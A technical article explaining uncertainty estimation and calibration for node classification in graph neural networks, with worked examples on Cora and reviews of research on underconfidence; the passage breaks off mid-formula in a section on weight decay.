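# Uncertainty estimation for node classification in graph neural networks, and how it differs from the case of independent inputs

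## Node classification, message passing and what uncertainty means

Node classification assigns a class to each node of a graph. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. Researchers usually classify nodes with a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that computes a representation of each node from its own data and that of its neighbours. Uncertainty estimation adds a number to each predicted class to indicate how far the prediction can be trusted. Most techniques for this come from work on separate inputs such as photographs, where the content of one image doesn't affect the prediction for another. In a graph, one node's data can affect the prediction for another, so a technique that works for photographs may or may not work as well.

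A standard example is Cora, a citation network whose nodes are 2,708 papers in seven classes and whose edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features are 1,433 numbers recording which words occur in it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their network the labels of only 20 papers per class, about 5% of the total, and it correctly classified 81.5% of 1,000 test papers. A comparable network that used the words but ignored the citations reached 55.1%. On two other citation networks, the accuracies were 70.3% against 46.5% (CiteSeer) and 79.0% against 71.4% (PubMed). Discarding the links would make the papers easier to treat as separate inputs, but would make the classifier much less accurate.

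### Message passing

A GNN uses the links through message passing. Every node starts with its features as its representation. In each layer the network computes a message from every neighbour, pools the messages with an operation that ignores their order (a sum or a mean, for instance), and combines the result with the node's current representation. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, write the layer as

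$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \gamma\Big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{j\in N(i)} \psi\big(h_i^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\ell)}\big)\Big),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the representation of node $i$ after $\ell$ layers, $N(i)$ is its set of neighbours, $\psi$ produces the messages, $\bigoplus$ pools them and $\gamma$ makes the update. The functions $\psi$ and $\gamma$ contain the weights that training adjusts, and all nodes share them. The division into messages and updates comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), which fits at least eight earlier models into it.

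Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is one of the simplest cases. It adds a link from each node to itself, takes a weighted sum over the neighbourhood and applies a trained matrix $W$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j^{(\ell)} W^{(\ell)}\Big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$, including its link to itself. After the last layer, a softmax function turns the raw class scores (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. With one layer, a node uses information from its direct neighbours, and each additional layer extends this reach by one link. Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation networks with two or three layers.

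The weights in a GCN's sum depend only on how many links the two nodes have. If a paper has one highly relevant neighbour and one irrelevant one with the same number of links, the GCN therefore gives both the same weight. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) replaced these fixed weights with learned ones. Its graph attention network (GAT) computes a score for each linked pair from the representations of both nodes, and a softmax over the neighbourhood turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The layer then uses these weights in a weighted sum, as in a GCN.

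An example with three papers shows how message passing affects a prediction. Suppose that B has links to A and C, and that each paper has a single feature, positive when its vocabulary suggests physics and negative when it suggests biology. A has the value 2, B has 1 and C has 3. A layer averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours. This is a variant of the GCN from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), without the trained weights and the nonlinearity. A logistic function then converts the resulting score $s$ into the probability of physics, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Now suppose that only C's feature changes, from 3 to −6.

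| Probability of physics | C's feature is 3 | C's feature is −6 |
|---|---|---|
| B, from its own feature only | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B, after one layer | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| A, after one layer | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A, after two layers | 0.85 | 0.56 |

B's predicted class flips between the two columns, even though its words are the same. A has no link to C, so one layer doesn't change A's prediction. With a second layer, the change in C reaches A through B and removes most of A's certainty. B's prediction also flips with the GCN's own weights (0.41 for each neighbour and 0.33 for B itself), going from 0.91 to 0.21.

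How much of the graph is available during training also matters. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) defines the transductive setting as one where the classifier only has to label instances that were already present at training time. Cora is normally a transductive benchmark, so the network trains with the words and links of all 2,708 papers, including the test papers, whose classes are hidden. The features of a test paper that cites a training paper therefore help shape the fitted weights.

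In the inductive setting, the classifier must also handle nodes added after training. Hamilton and colleagues had in mind systems that constantly receive new posts, users or videos, and they also tested on graphs entirely new to the model. One such test uses 24 graphs of interacting proteins, each from a different human tissue. Veličković and colleagues trained on 20 of them, tuned on two and tested on the last two. New nodes can also change the predictions for existing ones. If C, with its value of −6, joins the three-paper graph only after training, B's probability of physics drops from 0.82 to 0.27 as soon as C is added, even though the model has not been retrained.

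### Where independence fails

Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the class of one example gives no information about the class of another once the distribution is known, and a model can predict each example from its own features. Neither holds for Cora. A paper's topic is evidence about the topics of the papers it cites, so the data are dependent. A GNN also computes each prediction from the features of several nodes, so its outputs would be correlated even if the labels were not.

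The independence assumption therefore fails. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the tendency of similar nodes to connect, and distinguishes predictions "without network effects", which use only a node's own features, from predictions with them. The first row of the table above covers predictions without network effects, and the other three cover predictions with them. Dependent nodes can still be identically distributed. Some guarantees can also hold without independence because they need only exchangeability, the weaker condition that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

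Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, point out that a correction that treats all nodes uniformly ignores both the structure of the graph and the correlation between predictions. Dependence between nodes also affects how much a larger dataset helps. With i.i.d. data, every further example is a new draw from the process under study. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, note that observing more nodes does not necessarily bring more information about the same process.

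### Homophily and heterophily

In some graphs, connected nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. In others they tend to differ, which is called heterophily. Citation networks are homophilous because papers mostly cite work from their own area. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) gives fraudsters in a social network as an example of heterophily, since they rarely connect to other fraudsters.

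Homophily is usually measured by the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class. A paper with five neighbours, four of them in its own class, scores 0.8. Node homophily is the average of this share over all nodes, while edge homophily is the share of all edges that join two nodes of the same class. Cora has an edge homophily of 0.81, and the roman-empire dataset, which has 18 classes, has an edge homophily of 0.05.

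These shares mislead when one class dominates. If 90% of nodes belong to one class and links form at random, about 82% of links will join nodes of the same class (0.9² + 0.1²). Platonov and colleagues therefore recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts the share expected by chance and rescales the result so that a perfectly homophilous graph still scores 1. Cora's score barely changes, at 0.77. The score for questions, a two-class dataset, falls from 0.84 to 0.02, so almost all of its apparent homophily comes from class sizes.

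Heterophily does not by itself make nodes hard to classify. If physics papers link only to biology papers and vice versa, a neighbour's class determines a paper's class. Platonov and colleagues measure this with label informativeness, the fraction of the uncertainty about a node's class that one neighbour's class removes. In experiments on synthetic graphs, the accuracy of Hamilton and colleagues' GraphSAGE model had a rank correlation of 0.93 with label informativeness and 0.05 with adjusted homophily. For the GCN, the figures were 0.76 and 0.19. However, most of the real heterophilous datasets they examined had low label informativeness, which may partly explain why such graphs are considered difficult. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) likewise distinguishes whether similar nodes connect from how well a GNN performs.

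Whether neighbours tend to share a class matters for uncertainty because several graph methods let a confident prediction at one node raise confidence at its neighbours. This is sensible when neighbours do tend to share a class, but it needs another justification when they don't.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with full knowledge of the process that produces the data. For example, a paper that applies a method from physics to a problem in biology may have no clear class, however much training data is available. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more information should reduce it. It is high for a paper on a subject that rarely appears among the labelled papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks*, list the choice of network, the details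 of training, and a mismatch between training and test data among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. They describe this mismatch as common when a model trained on one graph has to classify nodes in another.

To put numbers on the two, researchers need more than one probability vector per node. A deep ensemble provides several: it consists of copies of one network that start training from different random weights. (Other methods make a single network output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such vectors.) The standard calculation then uses Shannon entropy,

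$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for the same node,

$$\text{total} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}.$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the mean of the entropies of the individual models' predictions. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It is never negative, and it grows as the models disagree more.

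Suppose one model outputs (0.9, 0.1) for two classes and another outputs (0.1, 0.9). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. The epistemic part arises because the predictions differ, and further data might settle which is right. If both models instead output (0.5, 0.5), the mean and the total stay the same, but the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is zero, because both predictions are that the classes are equally likely.

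The formula measures only disagreement between the models. If both models output (0.9, 0.1) for a paper that belongs to the second class, the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero, even if neither model has learned much about such papers. An ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is therefore informative only to the extent that its members are diverse.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, raise deeper objections. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum for a learner who finds every probability of a class between 0 and 1 equally plausible, but it is only 0.28 bits. It is the full 1 bit for a learner who is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 but does not know which, even though this learner has ruled out everything in between. They also argue that the aleatoric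 figure is just the learner's current guess, averaged over beliefs that may be wrong, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. The split therefore does not cleanly separate randomness in the data from what the model has failed to learn.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the entropy split as the most widely used, but adopts a version based on the variance of each class label. For the two contradictory models, that version divides a total uncertainty of 0.25 into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. Most work on graphs uses the entropy split, so its results are subject to the weaknesses that Wimmer and colleagues describe.

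### Measures of quality

The simplest uncertainty score is confidence, the highest class probability that a single model gives for a node. Confidence cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.5 in both of the two-model examples with a mean of (0.5, 0.5).

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Among all nodes with a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model classifies 80% correctly. A model is underconfident if its accuracy is higher than its confidence, and overconfident if its accuracy is lower. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made miscalibration a prominent concern. It reported that calibration had worsened even as classification error fell, and that temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single fitted number, was often the most effective remedy.

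Exact confidence values rarely repeat, so the usual measure sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, each weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Ten predictions in two bins show the arithmetic.

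| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.40 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.90 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. If all ten predictions are put in a single bin, mean confidence is 0.65, accuracy is 0.70 and the ECE is 0.05. The ECE falls only because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that the same cancellation can occur within any bin, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to how the bins are chosen. According to *A comprehensive review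 of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the ECE of a model whose calibration stays fixed also decreases as the number of test points rises, so figures from test sets of very different sizes are hard to compare.

ECE also doesn't measure whether predictions are useful. If 60% of cases belong to one class, a model that always assigns that class a probability of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between cases. Vieira and colleagues include a similar trivial predictor that ignores its input. On CiteSeer it had a better ECE than a GCN (0.069 against 0.142), but its accuracy was 7.7%, against 71.0% for the GCN. On a graph, averaging over all nodes can also hide a region where calibration is poor. Hsu and colleagues therefore assign each node the error of its bin and look at how that error varies with the node's position.

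Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, averaged over test nodes. A node scores 0.11 if its true class had probability 0.9 and 2.30 if it had 0.1, so lower is better. NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that, in expectation, only the true probabilities achieve the minimum. A model therefore cannot improve its expected score by reporting more or less certainty than the evidence warrants. On CiteSeer, NLL correctly ranks the GCN (0.929) ahead of the trivial predictor (1.792). However, NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a lower score does not show which of them improved. When Vieira and colleagues found a lower NLL for an ensemble than for a single network, they needed further tests to learn whether the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were better or it was only right more often.

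The last common measure concerns out-of-distribution nodes, whose features, links or class differ from what the model was trained on. A good uncertainty score should be higher for these unfamiliar nodes than for familiar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar node above a random familiar one. If two unfamiliar nodes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three familiar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

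AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether they are meaningful as probabilities. Halving all five scores would leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues caution that it also depends on which nodes the experimenter chose as unfamiliar. Meneghini and colleagues object more fundamentally to treating a high AUROC as proof that a score captures epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as information accumulates, and ranking the nodes of one fixed graph does not test whether the score does so.

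## How little was studied, and the reasons researchers give

Papers on uncertainty in graphs often begin by describing the subject as little studied. In 2021, Stadler and colleagues called uncertainty estimation for connected nodes "under-explored" but described the literature on independent inputs as rich. They cited a general survey of uncertainty, which they said had found few studies on GNNs and on semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels.

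Stadler and colleagues found that most existing methods for graphs were Bayesian, treating the network's weights or the graph itself as uncertain, or used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They objected that most of these papers reported accuracy on the task, and only a few tested the uncertainty estimates themselves, for example by checking whether they could identify misclassified nodes. Such tests were mainly what the field lacked, since a Bayesian design doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right.

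Five years later, Vieira and colleagues still describe uncertainty on graphs as "much less studied" than in the rest of deep learning, although they include molecules and road networks as well as node classification. Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, call it "a significant challenge", which describes how difficult it is, not how little it has been studied. All of these papers introduce a new method or finding, which gives their authors an incentive to present the field as open, so surveys and software provide a better check.

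### What the surveys cover

Two surveys of the field appeared in 2024. Wang and colleagues described theirs as the first systematic review of uncertainty in GNNs. They sort methods by how many networks each uses and whether the weights are fixed or random. They then review how researchers use the estimates to choose which nodes to label next, detect abnormal nodes, improve the network's accuracy, or make it easier to explain and harder to attack.

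Researchers have not agreed on common practices. To detect out-of-distribution nodes, some use total uncertainty, others epistemic uncertainty, and others vacuity, a measure of missing evidence. Researchers choosing which nodes to label usually rely on entropy, often without explaining why. Wang and colleagues also found no agreed metric for the quality of uncertainty estimates. Researchers who built uncertainty into the network itself rarely compared their methods with one another.

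*Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides the field differently, separating ways of representing uncertainty, such as Dirichlet distributions, from ways of handling it, such as correcting confidence after training. Neither survey counts all the papers in the field, but two summary tables by Chen and colleagues together list 32 different methods. Far fewer than 32 of these estimate uncertainty for node classification.

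| Methods in the two tables | Number |
|---|---|
| All methods | 32 |
| Designed for graphs | 26 |
| Designed for graphs and applied to node classification | 18 |
| As above, and produce or correct an uncertainty estimate | 12 |

Six of the 32 methods come from work on independent inputs. Another eight are for other tasks, such as predicting links or classifying whole graphs. Six more train a network to handle altered data. Chen and colleagues note that researchers usually judge such methods by their performance on that data, without testing uncertainty.

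The remaining 12 are only examples, so they don't give the size of the field either. For instance, the tables omit graph attention temperature scaling, a correction method from Hsu and colleagues that the survey discusses in its text. Measuring how far the graph case lags behind would also require a matching count of methods for independent inputs, and even then the counts would not show how well anyone had tested the methods.

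### What a software library includes

Software libraries give another indication of which methods have become standard, because their developers must choose what to implement and maintain. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) is a Python library that adds uncertainty estimates to existing models. Its developers argue that node-level problems violate the assumptions of standard methods, so they provide a separate family of methods for graphs. This family consists of the Graph Posterior Network (GPN), introduced by Stadler and colleagues, and two variants, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN. All three use the graph's links to estimate uncertainty.

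Methods designed for graphs are therefore available ready-made, but this is weak evidence that the field has agreed on them. Clemens Damke and Eyke Hüllermeier, who developed both variants in 2024, also co-wrote the library. Its benchmarks use images and tabular data, and graphs appear only in an illustration with a small synthetic dataset. There, LOP-GPN's errors all fell in regions where it reported high epistemic uncertainty, while GPN's epistemic uncertainty was more evenly spread and less informative.

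GPN builds on the Posterior Network, a method for independent inputs. In the benchmarks, the Posterior Network consistently did worse than a single ordinary network when models could decline to classify the images they were least sure of. This result may not carry over to graphs, but it shows that the library includes methods that perform poorly. Hofman and colleagues still list graphs among the settings where principled uncertainty estimation is "largely unexplored".

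### Why graphs received less attention

The most common explanation is that nodes depend on one another. Researchers disagree about when exchangeability still holds despite this dependence. Park and colleagues write that it rarely holds in practice on graphs. Chen and colleagues consider it a reasonable assumption when the labelled calibration nodes and the test nodes are spread uniformly over the graph, but not when the two sets come from different regions. Whether a method for independent inputs remains valid can therefore depend on how the nodes were selected.

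A node can also be unfamiliar in two ways, through its features or through its position in the network. In a citation network, a paper might use words that never occur in the training data but cite ordinary physics papers, or it might use the typical vocabulary of a physics paper but cite only biology papers. The second case doesn't arise for photographs classified independently, because they have no links to each other. A single uncertainty score doesn't show whether a paper's words or its citations are unusual.

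Data are scarce even when a graph has many nodes. A set of 1,000 independent photographs contains 1,000 observations, but Meneghini and colleagues treat an entire graph as one observation. Researchers usually have only one such graph, so they can't check an uncertainty estimate against repeated draws from the same process. Labels are also scarce, as in Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora.

Researchers also lacked a clear idea of what correct uncertainty on a graph would look like. Stadler and colleagues knew of only one earlier work that set out explicit requirements for node classification, and it dealt with graphs whose nodes have no features. It required a node without links to fall back on the prior prediction, and nodes with stronger beliefs to have more influence. Harder cases remained open, such as a paper with two neighbours, one confidently classified as physics and the other as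 biology. The paper might belong to both fields, or the model might have too little information about it. GPN treats such conflict as aleatoric uncertainty, while LOP-GPN allows it to count as epistemic.

Researchers cannot easily settle such questions with data, because nobody observes the true uncertainty. For some image datasets, several people label each image, and Hofman and colleagues use the distribution of those labels as a stand-in for aleatoric uncertainty. This check isn't possible on Cora, which has only one class per paper. Researchers can generate synthetic graphs with known uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues caution that it is hard to reproduce the complexity of real data this way.

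Another explanation is that researchers assumed methods from image work would carry over. Vieira and colleagues make this argument about deep ensembles, and a survey by Wang and colleagues illustrates it. Wang and colleagues state that ensembles of GNNs give more accurate predictions and more reliable uncertainty than single models. In support, they cite a paper on classifying whole graphs, a paper on forecasting travel demand and a general survey of deep neural networks, none of which is specifically about node classification. Vieira and colleagues found mixed results when they reviewed papers that had tested ensembles on graphs. Ensembles were hard to beat in some papers but barely distinguishable from a single network in others, and on a road network they did worse than a trivial predictor.

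The usual benchmarks made such assumptions harder to test. For years, the standard datasets were citation networks such as Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, which are small and homophilous. Small test sets make calibration hard to measure. If 1,000 test papers are split into ten confidence bins of 100, and a model's true accuracy in one bin is 80%, its measured accuracy there will typically be about 4 percentage points too high or too low by chance, even if the papers are independent. Because Cora is homophilous, methods that raise confidence when neighbours agree will tend to look good on it, but this gives little indication of how they would do on a graph where neighbours usually differ.

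Newer studies use a wider range of graphs. Park and colleagues tested their method, which predicts intervals for numerical values, on 19 synthetic and real benchmarks. Vieira and colleagues used eight datasets, but only Cora, CiteSeer and Tolokers2, a newer and larger graph, involve node classification. Their heterophilous graph, Chameleon, requires predicting a number for each node instead of a class. On Tolokers2, a predictor that ignores its input is right for 78.2% of the test nodes, compared with 85.4% for a GNN. Larger graphs are therefore not necessarily better tests of uncertainty, and results for heterophilous regression may not apply to classification.

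### Predictions for whole graphs

Some of the work the surveys cover concerns whole graphs, particularly molecules. Each molecule is a separate graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and the network makes one prediction per molecule, such as whether it is toxic. Messages pass only between atoms of the same molecule, so adding a molecule to the test set cannot change the prediction for any other molecule, whereas adding a paper to a citation network can change the predictions for its neighbours.

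This makes whole-graph prediction closer to the case of independent inputs. Researchers can treat molecules, like photographs, as separate draws from a distribution and use the standard methods with fewer changes. Stadler and colleagues therefore called uncertainty for molecules an "orthogonal problem", and a large literature on it would not show that researchers understand uncertainty for connected nodes. The distribution may still change at test time, for example when drug developers look for new molecules that differ from those in the training data. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark designed to test models under such a shift.

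Molecules also help separate two possible causes of trouble, dependence between examples and message passing itself. Vieira and colleagues found that ensembles brought only small gains on two molecular datasets, even though each molecule is a separate example. Dependence between test examples therefore can't fully explain the weak results of ensembles on graphs.

### What is well covered and what is recent

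Correcting confidence after training is now one of the better-studied topics. Chen and colleagues describe several methods designed for nodes. One uses a second GCN to spread confidence along the links, and another fits a separate temperature for each group of nodes with a similar share of same-class neighbours. A third changes the links of the input graph without changing the network's weights. Other researchers build the correction into training, so it needs no additional labelled data.

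Most of this work relies on homophily, however, and Chen and colleagues describe calibration on heterophilous graphs as underexplored. An earlier method, NETCONF, can represent both homophily and heterophily. It passes evidence about labels along the links, using a matrix of how strongly each pair of classes tends to connect, but it does not learn from detailed node features as a GNN does.

Work on graphs that change size is also recent. In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first statistical framework for testing whether epistemic uncertainty falls as a graph grows and the model is retrained on it.

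Nodes that arrive after training raise a different problem, because the graph changes while the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues note that work on conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels with a chosen probability of containing the true one, has mostly studied fixed graphs. In a social network, new users and links can keep changing the distribution, so a guarantee based on earlier nodes may not hold for later ones. Chen and colleagues found even less work on graph foundation models, which are trained on large collections of graphs and then adapted to a particular task, and no study that directly applied conformal prediction to these models.

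## Confidence and accuracy measured on benchmark graphs

Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019) appear to have been the first to measure the calibration of GNNs, in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* They trained a GCN, a GAT and a graph isomorphism network on eight graphs of citations, friendships and products often bought together. The results varied widely. On Cora, the GCN and the GAT had almost equal accuracies, 86.0% and 85.3%, but the GCN's ECE was 4.8% and the GAT's was 47.8%.

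At least 33 of the 48 percentage points of the GAT's ECE must come from underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong predictions, which was 14.7%.

The hardest task was to predict the relationship status of users of Friendster, a social network. The most accurate network, a version of the GCN, classified 35% of users correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four classes. Its ECE was only 4.4%, because most of its predictions were close to guesses and had suitably low confidence. Among predictions with a confidence above 50%, however, the calibration error was 17.2%, due to overconfidence. A logistic regression, which doesn't use the links, had similar accuracy and was also badly calibrated. The low accuracy and poor calibration on Friendster therefore don't seem to come from message passing.

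### The finding of underconfidence

In *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported that GCNs and GATs were underconfident, with accuracy higher than confidence in most confidence bins. They trained the models on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and CoraFull, a larger version of Cora with 70 classes, using 20, 40 or 60 labelled nodes per class. The result surprised them because image classifiers tend to be overconfident. A user who acts only on an underconfident model's high-confidence predictions will discard many correct ones.

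Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, also found underconfidence on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed in all five types of GNN they tested, each with the training settings from its original paper. On CiteSeer the ECE ranged from 11.9% for APPNP, a network that mixes each node's initial output back in at every step, to 53.6% for SGC, a GCN without nonlinear functions between its layers. Both classified about 72% of the papers correctly. The graph and labels were the same, so the size of the calibration error depends heavily on the network.

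### Five factors

Hsu and colleagues looked for patterns behind these errors. They trained two-layer GCNs and GATs on seven graphs: the three citation networks, two Amazon graphs of products bought together (Computers and Photo), and two co-authorship graphs (Coauthor CS and Coauthor Physics). In each graph they used 10% of the nodes for training, 5% for validation and 85% for testing. For comparison with independent inputs, they trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They identified five factors behind the errors.

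| Factor | Finding | Needs a graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall bias | GNNs are mostly underconfident; the image network is overconfident | No |
| Spread of entropy | Entropy varies more between nodes than between images | No |
| Distance to the nearest training node | Training nodes and their direct neighbours have smaller errors | Yes |
| Confidence relative to neighbours | Nodes less confident than their neighbours have larger errors | Yes |
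| Agreement with neighbours | Nodes that share a predicted class with most neighbours have smaller errors | Yes |

Coauthor Physics was an exception to the overall bias, since both networks were well calibrated on it.

For the fourth factor, they subtract the mean confidence of a node's neighbours from its own confidence $c_i$:

$$\Delta_i = c_i - \operatorname{mean}\{c_j : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}.$$

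A paper with a confidence of 0.5 whose neighbours have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 scores −0.3. For the fifth, they count the neighbours whose predicted class agrees with the node's own ($n_a$) and those whose predicted class differs ($n_d$), and compute

$$\log\frac{n_a+1}{n_d+1}.$$

This score depends on both the number of neighbours and the proportion that agree. With natural logarithms, a paper with four agreeing neighbours and one disagreeing neighbour scores 0.92, while a paper with 40 agreeing and 10 disagreeing scores 1.32, although 80% of neighbours agree in both cases.

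Hsu and colleagues assign the same error to every node in a confidence bin, wherever the node is in the graph, which limits what the last three factors mean. Suppose a bin contains 100 papers, all with a confidence of 0.6. The model correctly classifies 80% of the 50 papers that are close to a training paper and 40% of the 50 that are far away. Accuracy in the bin is 60%, so every paper gets an error of zero, even though the model is underconfident about the near papers and overconfident about the far ones.

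The three graph factors thus show which nodes tend to fall into badly calibrated bins, but not whether the accuracy of predictions made with a confidence of 0.6 varies across the graph. The link between relative confidence and calibration may be partly automatic, because nodes with lower confidence than their neighbours tend to have low absolute confidence, and so tend to fall into the same bins.

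### Correlation and cause

The graph factors are also correlated. If 5% of nodes are labelled at random, a node with two neighbours has a 10% chance of being next to a labelled node, and a node with 20 neighbours has a 64% chance, so well-connected nodes are usually closer to training nodes. In a homophilous graph, a labelled neighbour probably belongs to the same class, and message passing makes the two representations more alike, which raises agreement. Small errors near training nodes could therefore come from the labels, the number of links or the shared class. Hsu and colleagues did not vary one of these while holding the others fixed.

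The comparison with images has a similar weakness. ResNet-20 has ten times as many layers as the GNNs, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the 10% of Cora used for training is about 270 papers. Either difference could affect confidence. Training the same small network on the same papers with the citations removed would be a closer control.

Liu and colleagues did remove links at random, in proportions ranging from none to all. This experiment could have isolated the effect of the graph, but their main conclusion from it was that the GAT had a lower ECE than the GCN at every level of removal on Cora and CiteSeer.

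### Weight decay on the final layer

*Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the underconfidence to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that is meant to prevent overfitting. The penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength.

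Their argument begins with a single training step. In the final layer, the raw score for class $i$ is the product of the class's weight vector $w_i$ and the node's representation $h$. With learning rate $\eta$, plain gradient descent on one training node changes the weights to

$$w_i' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i - \eta\,(s_i-y_i)\,h,$$

where $s_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The second term moves the weights towards the correct answer. Weight decay appears only in the first term, where it shrinks the old weights and thereby their contribution to the scores. This is the same as dividing that contribution by a temperature

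$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\eta\lambda} > 1.$$

A temperature above 1 brings probabilities closer together. For example, with two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.73 without changing the predicted class.

With a typical learning rate of 0.01 and decay of 0.0005, $\tau$ is about 1.000005 for one step, and 200 steps would shrink the scores by only 0.1%. This figure is only a rough guide because the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients. The part of the theory about the weights at the end of training is more informative.

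At the optimum, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training errors. Summing over the training nodes $v$ gives

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{v}(y_{v,i}-s_{v,i})\,h_v.$$

Training nodes of class $i$ enter this sum with a positive sign and all others with a negative one, so $w_i$ acts as a prototype of its class. Weight decay also prevents complete confidence. If the model gave every training node's true class a probability of 1, every term in the sum would be zero, and so would the weights. All classes would then be equally likely, which contradicts the assumption. The probabilities in the sum depend on the weights, so halving $\lambda$ does not simply double $w_i$.

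The last step compares the optimal weights under two strengths of decay, with the representations held fixed. At each strength, the weights optimal for that strength have a penalized loss no higher than that of the other set. Adding these two inequalities cancels the classification losses and shows that weaker decay never gives a smaller sum of squared weights. For $c$ classes, the mean squared distance between prototypes is $2/(c-1)$ times that sum. Weaker decay therefore tends to move the prototypes apart, which increases the differences between raw scores and raises confidence. Because the result concerns an average distance, it does not guarantee higher confidence for each test node, and in real training the earlier layers also change.

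None of these steps uses the links between nodes. The vector $h$ could equally represent a photograph, so this argument alone cannot explain why GNNs and image classifiers err in opposite directions.

The graph enters in a separate result about message passing, for a GNN without nonlinear functions. Let $\rho$ be the share of a node's final representation that comes from training nodes of class $i$. Suppose that those training nodes start within a distance $\delta$ of the class prototype and all other nodes within a larger distance $R$. The node's final representation then lies within

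$$R-\rho\,(R-\delta)$$

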